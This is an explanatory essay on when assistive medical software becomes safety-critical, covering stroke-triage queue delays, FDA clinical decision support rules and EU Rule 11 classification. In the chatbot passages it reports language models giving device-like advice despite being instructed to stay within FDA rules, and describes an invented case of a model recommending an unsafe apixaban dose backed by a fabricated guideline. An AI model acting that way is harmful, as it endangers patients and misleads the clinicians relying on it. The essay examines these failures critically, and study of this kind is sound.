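# When an assistive AI function becomes safety-critical, and how oversight should scale with it

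## Assistive functions, intended purpose and risk classes

An assistive function is a software function whose output informs or prepares a decision or action that a person then takes. Examples include software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, ranks job applicants, summarises a case file or proposes a route to a driver. Such software can sometimes do a lot of damage even though a person has the last word. Regulators of medical software have had to decide when it can, and they still disagree about how to tell.

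An optimising function improves speed, cost, order or efficiency, as when a program sorts a work queue, and its purpose is not to protect anyone. A safety-critical function is one whose error or failure can lead to death, injury or serious damage. A function can be assistive, optimising and safety-critical at once, because "assistive" refers to who acts on the output and "optimising" to what the buyer wanted from it, and neither depends on what happens when the output is wrong.

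### A list of head scans

A hospital radiologist reads scans from a list, normally in the order they arrive. Some hospitals run software that analyzes each head scan first and moves suspected strokes to the top. It usually looks for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. The software makes no diagnosis and removes nothing from the list, so the radiologist still reads every scan.

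*Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a review of emergency stroke care, estimates that 1.9 million neurons are lost for every minute a typical large-vessel stroke goes untreated. The first product of this kind, Viz.ai's ContaCT, sends an alert to a specialist's phone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics as *DEN170073*, compares notification times for 44 strokes that the software caught. The alert went out about 7 minutes after the scan on average, against 59 minutes for notification under usual practice.

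Patients whose strokes the software misses may wait longer for their scans to be read. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) averaged the test results of 12 products that the FDA, the team's employer, had cleared for this blockage. The products flagged 92% of the scans that showed a blockage and correctly left 91% of the others unflagged. Suppose 1,000 patients have the relevant scan and 125 of them have a blockage, the rate used in the paper. The software flags about 115 of the strokes and misses about 10. It also flags about 75 patients who have no blockage. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which the radiologist reads every flagged scan before any unflagged one. The 10 missed strokes would therefore be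 read after any of the 75 false alarms on the same list.

How much longer they wait depends on how busy the list is. Queueing theory gives a compact answer for one radiologist who finishes each scan before opening the next, when scans arrive at random and flagged and unflagged scans take equally long on average. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the share of the radiologist's time that all incoming scans fill, and ρ₊ the share that flagged scans alone fill. The average waits are then:

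- without the software: Sρ / (1 − ρ)
- flagged scans: Sρ / (1 − ρ₊)
- unflagged scans: Sρ / ((1 − ρ)(1 − ρ₊))

Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that each scan takes 30 minutes and that the stroke software could read 30% of the scans. They set ρ at 0.8 for a moderately busy clinic. Under these assumptions, every patient waits 120 minutes without the software. With it, a flagged patient waits about 25 minutes, and a patient whose stroke the software misses waits about 126 minutes.

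The six-minute penalty is small, but it grows to about 33 minutes at a ρ of 0.95. It also grows if the hospital adds a second program that flags a kind of bleeding around the brain and puts all flagged cases into one group at the front of the queue. At the original ρ of 0.8, the patient with the missed stroke then waits about 27 minutes longer than with no software. These figures are averages from a model. In simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues, patients with an urgent bleed that no program was designed to detect also waited longer, while the targeted patients waited less. The researchers had no hospital records to check their simulation of several programs, but an earlier version with one program and one disease was consistent with clinical data.

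On these figures, the software benefits stroke patients as a group, since many gain an hour and a half and few lose minutes, but its errors can still injure people. Among 423 patients in *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, each further 15 minutes between the onset of the stroke and the start of the procedure to clear the artery was associated with roughly 8% lower odds of a better recovery at 90 days.

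### From wrong output to harm

Engineers of medical devices usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 14971, the field's risk-management standard, uses this definition. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) builds on it. That document comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators work out common terms. The definition fits awkwardly with software that only informs people, because such software doesn't injure anyone directly. Its hazards are late, wrong or missing information, and the harm comes from what someone does next.

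That route has four links. The software produces a wrong output, nobody notices, somebody acts on it, and the action hurts a patient. Written as probabilities, each conditional on the links before it:

P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(nobody notices) × P(somebody acts on it) × P(the action does harm)

"Acts" has to include leaving something undone, such as leaving a scan for later.

Saying that "a person decides" expresses a hope that the second link, P(nobody notices), is small. It gives no information about how often the software errs or how bad the harm would be, and for some functions even the hope is misplaced. In the stroke list, a missed stroke looks exactly like a healthy scan that the software correctly left alone, so the radiologist has nothing to question until the scan comes up. By then the delay has already happened, even though the radiologist made every decision.

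IMDRF works through a case with the same blind spot, in which software searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows clinicians only the patients who score above a threshold. IMDRF still judges that the risks may not have a notably high impact, because the condition progresses slowly, the output isn't urgent, and routine care offers other chances to find missed patients. If the software looked for a blocked artery instead, the severity would be much greater even though the second link would hardly change.

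The chain is harder to quantify than to describe. According to IMDRF, there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software fails, so it suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the later links where possible. It also wants makers and regulators to categorise the risk before they take any safeguards into account. Both choices focus the assessment on what happens if the software is wrong.

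The answer also depends on what the software is compared with. FDA reviewers reasoned in 2018 that if ContaCT missed a stroke, no alert would go out and the hospital would find the case in the usual way, "without interruption". That seems right for an alert that leaves the worklist unchanged. It is less convincing for software that reorders the list. *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the FDA's rule for the whole category, identifies moving other patients' images down the list as a risk to health.

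### Intended purpose

The law starts from a product's intended purpose (in US law, the "intended use") rather than its algorithm. The intended purpose is what the maker says the product is for in its label, instructions and marketing. A full statement covers the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting and the place of the output in the clinical workflow. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. A stroke detector sold to rule strokes out could therefore be a different and more worrying product than the same detector sold to sort a list.

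This gives makers a good deal of control over how regulators see their software, but clinicians may not use it as the label intends. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to hospitals and doctors, reported signs from real-world use that providers might not know these products were for prioritising only. It reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage and that using the software for diagnosis could end in injury or death. A doctor who takes a missing flag to mean there is no blockage is using a sorting tool for diagnosis, even though its label has not changed.

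### Two legal questions

People often confuse whether medical software is a medical device with which risk class it belongs to. The risk class is the legal category that determines how much evidence and outside checking a device needs, and only devices have one. Even a device in the lowest class must comply with device law, which doesn't apply to software that falls outside the definition of a device.

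In 2016, the US Congress removed some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software must meet four conditions to qualify, one of which concerns whether a professional can review the basis of its recommendations. The stroke list fails a different condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The stroke list is therefore a device, even though FDA described ContaCT as "a type of clinical decision support software" when it allowed the product on to the market.

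US law puts every new type of device into class III, the strictest, whatever its risk, until the FDA moves it. Viz.ai asked for a lower class for ContaCT in September 2017, and the FDA placed it in class II in February 2018. Later products of the same type could then follow a shorter route by showing that they were substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 programs that prioritise medical images for strokes and other urgent conditions.

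The European Union has a separate term for each question. "Qualification" determines whether software is a medical device, and "classification" determines its risk class. The main guidance is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), which representatives of the member states endorse but which is not binding. Both answers depend almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, and hardly at all on how it works, according to *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explainer by the consultancy OpenRegulatory. For most software, Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the class, mainly according to the harm that a decision based on the output could cause.

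The classes don't correspond one to one, although they look similar on paper. In the EU, much of the difference between them is in how closely a notified body examines the product. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before sale.

| Class | What it demands |
|---|---|
| US class I | General controls, the basic rules for all devices; usually no FDA review before sale |
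| US class II | Special controls as well, such as specified performance tests and labelling; usually a premarket notification showing equivalence to a device already on sale |
| US class III | Premarket approval, for which the maker must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective |
| EU class I | The maker compiles the technical file and declares conformity itself; for ordinary software, no notified body |
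| EU class IIa | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and checks a sample of technical files, at least one for each broad category of device |
| EU class IIb | The same audit with closer sampling, generally at least one file for each narrower group of devices |
| EU class III | A notified body examines the technical file of every device |

A plain image viewer is an example of US class I software, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. For the stroke list, class II special controls include test results showing that the software speeds up triage and a label warning of situations in which it may fail.

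### Four tests

Regulators and standard-setters use four main tests to decide how dangerous a function is, and its risk class records that decision. The first is whether a professional can examine the basis of a recommendation and reach a judgement without relying mainly on the recommendation. The second is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. The third, which comes from product-safety law and also appears in the EU's AI Act, is whether the function protects people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The fourth is how independently the software acts, on a scale from giving information to acting with no person in between.

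## The view that a professional's ability to check the output decides

Under US law, whether clinical decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on independent review, meaning a professional's ability to check the basis of a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, excludes five categories of software from the definition of a medical device under certain conditions. Clinical decision support is one of these categories, and independent review is the most distinctive of its four conditions.

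### The case for leaving checkable software alone

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for the software industry, explained the reasoning in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* as the bill went to the Senate. He argued that software is "really simply supporting the physician" if the physician can see the underlying information and double-check the recommendation.

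A doctor who looks up a drug interaction in a handbook is responsible for what she prescribes, and nobody expects the FDA to approve the handbook. Software that finds the same entry faster and shows her the source leaves her in much the same position. She may also know things about the patient that aren't in the record, and she risks losing her licence if she gets it wrong. On this view, the probability that nobody notices a wrong output before it causes harm is low enough that regulators don't need to measure how often the software errs.

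Regulating such tools also means that patients wait longer for useful ones or never get them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who worried that makers would deliberately limit what their products can do to avoid device law, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In a 2023 petition described in Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, argued that restricting the information a physician can obtain, and so pass on to a patient, raises free-speech problems under the US Constitution.

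Congress limited the exemption. It doesn't cover software that meets the legal criteria for class III. The government can also bring a function back under device law, after notice and a period for comment, if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. But makers' duty to report injuries to the FDA also comes from device law, so evidence about an exempt product may be slow to arrive.

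### The four criteria

The FDA explains the criteria mostly through examples, including some pairs of similar products in which one meets a criterion and the other doesn't. A product must meet all four criteria, so the passing examples below for the first three assume that the doctor can also review the basis of the advice.

**Images and signals.** The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A program that reads a radiologist's written report of low bone density and small fractures, and then lists follow-up options, meets this requirement because a person has already interpreted the image. A program that analyses brain images to tell whether a stroke was caused by a blockage or by bleeding does not.

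**Medical information.** What the software displays, analyses or prints must be medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline. Software that takes a laboratory glucose result and a diagnosis of prediabetes and lists next steps passes. Software that takes readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and warns the doctor of low blood sugar fails, because the FDA treats a stream of readings as a pattern. The agency admits that the two lie on a continuum. This criterion adds little in the guidance, since every example that fails it also fails the one on images and signals.

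**Recommendations to a professional.** The software must support a health professional's judgement, not replace or direct it. A program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin meets this requirement. A program that estimates whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for those at high risk does not, because FDA officials regard its output as a specific directive in an urgent situation. An insulin calculator for people with diabetes also fails, because its user is a patient.

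The software must let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. One example that passes ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. It provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. An example that fails ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. Neither use is urgent, and in both cases the FDA assumes the user is trained and has enough time.

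The chemotherapy example is outside device law even though a bad ranking could do serious harm. None of the four criteria directly measures how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt someone. In a 2019 draft, the FDA did use IMDRF's risk categories to help decide which products to concentrate on.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Lawyers saw early on that the wording left much undefined. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* pointed out that the Act gave no standard for telling support from direction or for deciding whether a professional could "independently review" anything.

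The FDA took a strict position in its final guidance of September 2022. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic found the guidance's clarity helpful. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency in February 2023 to rescind the guidance, calling it an "end run around" the Act, as RAPS reported. Senator Bill Cassidy also thought the guidance departed from the law, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The FDA denied the petition in January 2025. A year later, it loosened some of the positions it had defended, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026).

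The FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment, although it had received 67 sets of comments on the 2019 draft. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who advise device companies, call the omission unusual for changes of this size. Anyone may still comment on the guidance, but Covington notes that the agency may not act on comments until the next revision.

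In 2022 the FDA held that software offering one specific answer, instead of a list of options, was a device. It cited automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of any, instead of checking for oneself. The agency reasoned that a doctor who sees only one answer is more likely to take it as correct. It treated a risk score for a specific disease the same way, according to the transcript by Innolitics.

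Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a single recommendation is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device law against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The policy now also covers some risk scores. The FDA can withdraw this policy more easily than it could reverse a decision that these products were not devices.

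The FDA has not explained how a maker should show that only one option is appropriate. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* offers a sensible reading, which is that the agency still expects a list but accepts that some lists have one item. This approach removes the incentive to pad a good recommendation with worse ones. It doesn't resolve the agency's earlier concern about automation bias, since a doctor may accept a single recommendation too readily even when giving only one is appropriate.

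The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under its third criterion, on recommendations. The 2026 guidance drops that exclusion and relies on the fourth criterion, on independent review, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. The 2022 guidance already included this point under the fourth criterion, although lawyers often describe the change as a move from the third criterion to the fourth. The FDA reissued the 2026 guidance on January 29 to delete some leftover references, but many of its examples of urgent software are still listed as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

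The practical result is nearly the same, but the new arrangement makes more sense. Urgent advice is still advice, but the professional has no chance to check it.

**Disclosure.** Both versions recommend that the maker provide:

- the software's purpose, its users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the study results
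- information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The main difference is in how the FDA wants makers to describe the algorithm. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user. This summary "could include" the logic or methods. The FDA also wants makers to avoid overloading doctors with information. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the old requirements seemed virtually impossible to meet, and they expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome the change.

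The revision contains no new policy for software that advises patients, although the 2019 draft had proposed one. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance mentions AI only once, as "AI/ML techniques" in a parenthetical list of methods.

### Whether anyone can check a single output

A neural network calculates its answer using a great many numerical weights learned in training. Its maker can describe in plain language what data it was trained on and how well it did in tests. A doctor who reads this learns how often the software is right, but not whether it is right about her patient, which is what she has to decide.

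The FDA seems to recognise the problem. One of its examples of a product that fails suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Although the use isn't urgent and the label gives summary results, the product fails, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. So a general description is not enough, at least in that example. It is harder to say how much more a maker has to provide now that the agency accepts a summary of the general approach.

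Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this worse. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Xu (2026) argues that they fail independent review in three ways. The basis of an answer is a series of probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and any explanation the model produces afterwards is only more output. Its citations may be false, and real ones may not support the claim. A confident recommendation can also hide the model's uncertainty.

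Xu illustrates this with an invented case. An 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The prescribing information recommends a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet two of three conditions on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The model recommends 5 mg and cites a made-up guideline. A busy doctor approves the dose and the patient has a severe bleed.

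A defender of the exemption could reply that the doctor never needed to understand the model, only to compare three numbers with the drug's label, which takes a minute or two. This is a good reply when a professional can quickly find the right answer independently. But the doctor would then be checking the answer by redoing the task, and the on-screen explanation would have contributed nothing, or would have discouraged her from checking.

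No such route exists for other tasks. The FDA now tolerates some software that estimates a patient's risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, if it draws on published evidence and meets the other criteria. A surgeon can confirm that the inputs are correct and that the estimate looks reasonable, but can't look up the patient's true risk. Independent review therefore works best for software that retrieves facts or applies published rules, and much less well for learned predictions, where test results matter more than explanations. Gonzalez and Newberger, whose clients stand to gain from the looser rules, also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated.

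### How urgent is "time-critical"?

The FDA has never defined "time-critical", and its examples only narrow it down. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this leaves everything in between unclear. Software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital care is time-critical, though the agency specifies no period. Yet software that uses daily blood tests to recommend intravenous fluids for a hospital patient can qualify for the exemption.

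Industry lawyers also dispute the reasoning behind the rule. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The evidence in the guidance is thin, but the narrower claim that people check less when they have less time doesn't depend on that paper. Only experiments can show how many errors clinicians catch when they do have time.

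The agency has made some exceptions. In answers published in December 2024 and summarised by Medmarc, it said that software for urgent decisions may retrieve laboratory results or a patient's history without counting as a device. This fits the exemption's logic fairly well, because a doctor can use a test result in an emergency without assessing anyone's reasoning.

### Chatbots that nobody sells as decision support

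The guidance assumes a product with a stated purpose and a limited range of outputs, and a general chatbot has neither. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of advice that makes software a medical device, across a range of scenarios. The team's preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), reports that the models did this even when the researchers had instructed them to stay within the FDA's rules. It happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. The FDA thinks professionals are least likely to check the output in an emergency.

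Those models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but warnings to users have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language-model outputs in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reported that ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, put the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health-technology hazards for 2026.

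The exemption is only partly responsible for this. A chatbot that diagnoses patients fails the third criterion, and one that gives doctors urgent advice fails the fourth. The makers of general chatbots mostly don't claim the exemption, because they deny that their products have a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, for example, it said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment.

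The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this disclaimer shouldn't settle the matter. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the maker's knowledge of what customers do with it, as well as from its marketing. By this argument, if OpenAI knows that people will ask for diagnoses and doesn't prevent it, diagnosis is part of the intended use. That inference is contestable because failing to block a use is not obviously the same as intending it. Hardian Health finds the position of OpenEvidence, a broad medical question-answering tool, similarly unclear because a doctor can enter a patient's details and get back a single diagnosis.

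The FDA asked for views on generative AI devices in August 2026, and opinion among respondents is far from settled. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks that software outside the legal definition of a device stay outside any new framework. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers want makers to be accountable for the safety and performance of their generative AI devices, because the groups believe makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups are talking about regulated devices, but if they are right, the case for the exemption has a problem, because it relies on doctors being able to evaluate the software themselves.

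### The stroke list under the four criteria

The stroke list fails the first criterion, which concerns images, so it is a device whether or not the radiologist can check its output. Yet few users are better placed to check, since a radiologist who opens a flagged scan can see whether an artery is blocked.

Removing the image analysis would not be enough to exempt stroke software. Software in another of the FDA's examples combines a radiologist's reported findings with other information from the patient's admission and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The agency still treats it as a device because the output is specific and the decision is urgent.

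Better disclosure would not help with missed strokes. The fourth criterion is about the basis of the recommendations that software presents, and when software misses a stroke, it presents no recommendation.

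## The view that the harm from a wrong output decides

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) and the European Union use tests that start with the harm a patient could suffer if someone relied on the software and it was wrong. The US criteria do not measure this harm.

### The case for starting with harm

On this view, a dosing calculator's class should be set by the worst plausible result of relying on it. If the calculator recommends ten times the right dose of morphine and a nurse enters that dose into a working infusion pump, the patient gets the same overdose as if a faulty pump had delivered ten times the right dose. The nurse could catch the calculator's error, but hospitals buy dosing calculators so that nurses can rely on them. The test counts only plausible results because almost any medical error can kill someone with enough bad luck, and counting every such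 possibility would put all software in the top class.

Another argument for this view is that someone has to choose the class before most of the evidence about a product exists. Nobody knows then how often the software will err in ordinary hospitals or how often a tired doctor will notice, but doctors already know what an untreated stroke does to a brain. And if a regulator lowers the class on the assumption that professionals will catch the errors, the maker may never have to test whether they do.

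### The 2014 matrix

IMDRF turned this idea into a table in its 2014 framework, *Software as a Medical Device: Possible Framework for Risk Categorization*. The rows describe the patient's condition:

- **Critical:** accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.
- **Serious:** the disease moves less quickly and is often curable, but mistakes can lead to unnecessary procedures, such as biopsies, or to lasting harm.
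- **Non-serious:** the disease progresses slowly and predictably, and patients need only minor treatment.

The columns describe the role of the information. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, reproduces two of the definitions. Software informs clinical management if it sets out options or gathers relevant information without triggering any immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping with a diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or spotting early signs of disease. The remaining column covers software that treats or diagnoses, where a person or another device acts on the output immediately or soon afterwards.

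| Patient's condition | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Category IV is the most dangerous. If the rows are numbered from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical) and the columns from 1 (inform) to 3 (treat or diagnose), the category is row + column − 2, with a minimum of I. One step in severity thus counts as much as one step in the software's role. This equal weighting is a convention that IMDRF didn't derive from injury data.

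Three products from the earlier examples show how the matrix works. A program that reads brain images to tell whether a blockage or a bleed caused a stroke diagnoses a critical condition, so it belongs in category IV. If it mistakes a bleed for a blockage, the patient could be given a drug that dissolves clots, which can kill someone who is bleeding. The chemotherapy program informs a doctor of options for a life-threatening disease, so it belongs in category II. Software that searches health records for prediabetes looks for early signs of a condition that develops slowly, which puts it in category I. Arguably it also diagnoses prediabetes, which would put it in category II.

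### What IMDRF added in 2025

IMDRF's 2025 document on software risk, known as N81, supplements the matrix. The 2014 framework covered only standalone software, while N81 also covers software inside hardware devices. N81 lists product features under four headings: the medical problem, the context of use, the software's function and how the software changes over time.

The assessor works out why each feature matters to the intended purpose, then looks for dangerous situations the feature could create. These can come from deliberate design as well as from faults. The prediabetes software, for instance, hides patients below its threshold even when it works as its maker planned. IMDRF also counts a loss of effectiveness as harm, so a bias that makes a hospital's decisions worse is a harm even before any patient is known to have been injured.

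The matrix can miss differences that this method picks up. IMDRF compares two versions of software that relieves pain through a therapeutic experience. One is for cancer patients, who use it alongside their painkillers, and the other is for people with osteoarthritis who can't take other pain medicine. Cancer is the more serious disease, but IMDRF suggests that the osteoarthritis version could carry the higher risk, because those patients have no alternative if it fails.

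IMDRF says N81 is not a checklist, and its reasons are fairly convincing. The features depend on one another and don't carry equal weight, so checking them one by one wouldn't give an answer. Users in different countries may also understand the same information differently, and each country has its own law. IMDRF therefore doesn't assign any product a single correct category. It can leave the category open because it writes no laws, but a legislature has to settle it so that makers know before sale whether they need an outside assessor.

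### Rule 11 step by step

The EU's answer is Rule 11, together with some general rules on how to apply it. The current version works as follows:

1. Software that drives or influences another device takes that device's class, unless another rule gives a higher one. Software that steers a surgical robot takes the robot's class.
2. Other software starts in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
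3. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible decline.
4. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
5. All other software is in class I.
6. If several of these provisions apply, the strictest one decides.

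Hardly any software reaches step 5. Software is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and it usually serves that purpose by giving someone information to act on. Software that qualifies as a device therefore nearly always meets the condition for class IIa too. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, virtually no medical device software is in class I under the current wording.

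The words "may cause" in step 3 also create a problem because they set no minimum probability. A program that helps a family doctor tell a cold from pneumonia could be put in class III because missed pneumonia is sometimes fatal. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance avoids most such results by using IMDRF's matrix. It puts category IV in class III, category III in class IIb, and categories I and II in class IIa. The prediabetes software and the chemotherapy program are therefore in the same class.

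### What it costs to class software too high

A maker whose software moves from class I to class IIa has to pay a notified body and wait for its assessment. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, an EU evaluation of the device rules found some "unnecessary up-classification" of software, particularly where a tool contributes only indirectly to a clinical decision or has little effect on patients.

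Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the same evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays before patients get new devices. MedTech Europe's industry statement, *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025), adds that some products have become less available and that the pressure on small firms is unsustainable. The EU has already had to extend the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) links these extensions to notified bodies' limited capacity and the risk of shortages.

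This is good evidence that the system as a whole is slow and expensive, but weaker evidence against Rule 11, because the bottlenecks also affect implants and surgical tools, and many of the complaints come from companies that would save money if their products were in a lower class. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity for innovation, which is plausible but hard to measure. In Citeline's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’*, a regulatory consultant who spent 300 hours writing a guide for confused manufacturers rejects the criticism.

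### The December 2025 redraft

The Commission proposed a new Rule 11 on December 16, 2025. One of its officials said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid classing software too high, RAPS reported. The new text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025). Software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring would start in class I instead of class IIa. Three exceptions would then raise the class:

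- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or an irreversible decline in health.
- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation with a risk of causing a serious decline or a surgical intervention, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

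Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this text. Gleiss Lutz expects medical software to be in class I generally and calls this a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the redraft confirms that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or higher. The German digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), welcomes the intention but thinks the draft doesn't achieve it, and COCIR concludes that class I "appears not possible".

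The plain wording supports the sceptics' reading. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions cover all three, so software for a minor ailment would start in class I and move straight to class IIa because its situation is non-serious.

A more generous reading, though, would put the prediabetes software in class I. The exceptions deal separately with software that drives or informs care in critical and serious situations, which suggests that the bare phrases "in a critical situation" and "in a serious situation" refer only to software that treats or diagnoses. If "in a non-serious situation" also refers only to such software, then software that just drives or informs the care of a minor condition falls under no exception and stays in class I.

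| Patient's condition | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa (generous reading: I) | IIa (generous reading: I) | IIa |

This table matches the one in the current guidance unless the generous reading is adopted, so the redraft would otherwise mostly turn that guidance into law. The generous reading changes two of the nine cells. Those cells may contain many products, but software for serious or critical conditions would still need a notified body, so Gleiss Lutz's expectation looks too optimistic under either reading.

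The generous reading makes better sense of the draft as a whole. If the bare phrases cover every kind of software, a program that only informs doctors in a critical situation could fall under both the class IIa and class III exceptions, and the stricter class would apply. The distinction between informing and driving would then have little effect on classification. But a company can't safely plan around the generous reading while the harsher one remains possible.

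COCIR's complaint that the key terms are too open to interpretation therefore seems justified. It points out that "risk of causing" could refer to the output, the disease, the surrounding situation or the whole chain of events. It is also unclear whether software must both gather information and offer several options to count as informing. If it must, a program that gives one answer would count as driving. Makers also write their own statements of intended purpose, so two companies could describe similar products differently, one as informing and the other as driving.

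Other parts of the proposal would make class IIa less burdensome, which may matter more to manufacturers than the dispute over class I. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body would normally assess the technical file of one representative device. It could do routine audits every 24 months instead of every 12 if earlier results were good and no safety concerns had come up. Certificates would have an expiry date only in exceptional cases.

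### Where Parliament and Council stand

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have equal say in the decision (European Parliament, 2025). The EESC (2026), an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed the proposal in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The Council was still preparing its position in mid-November, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.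 The current Rule 11 applies until a text agreed by Parliament and the Council takes effect.

### Whether severity is enough

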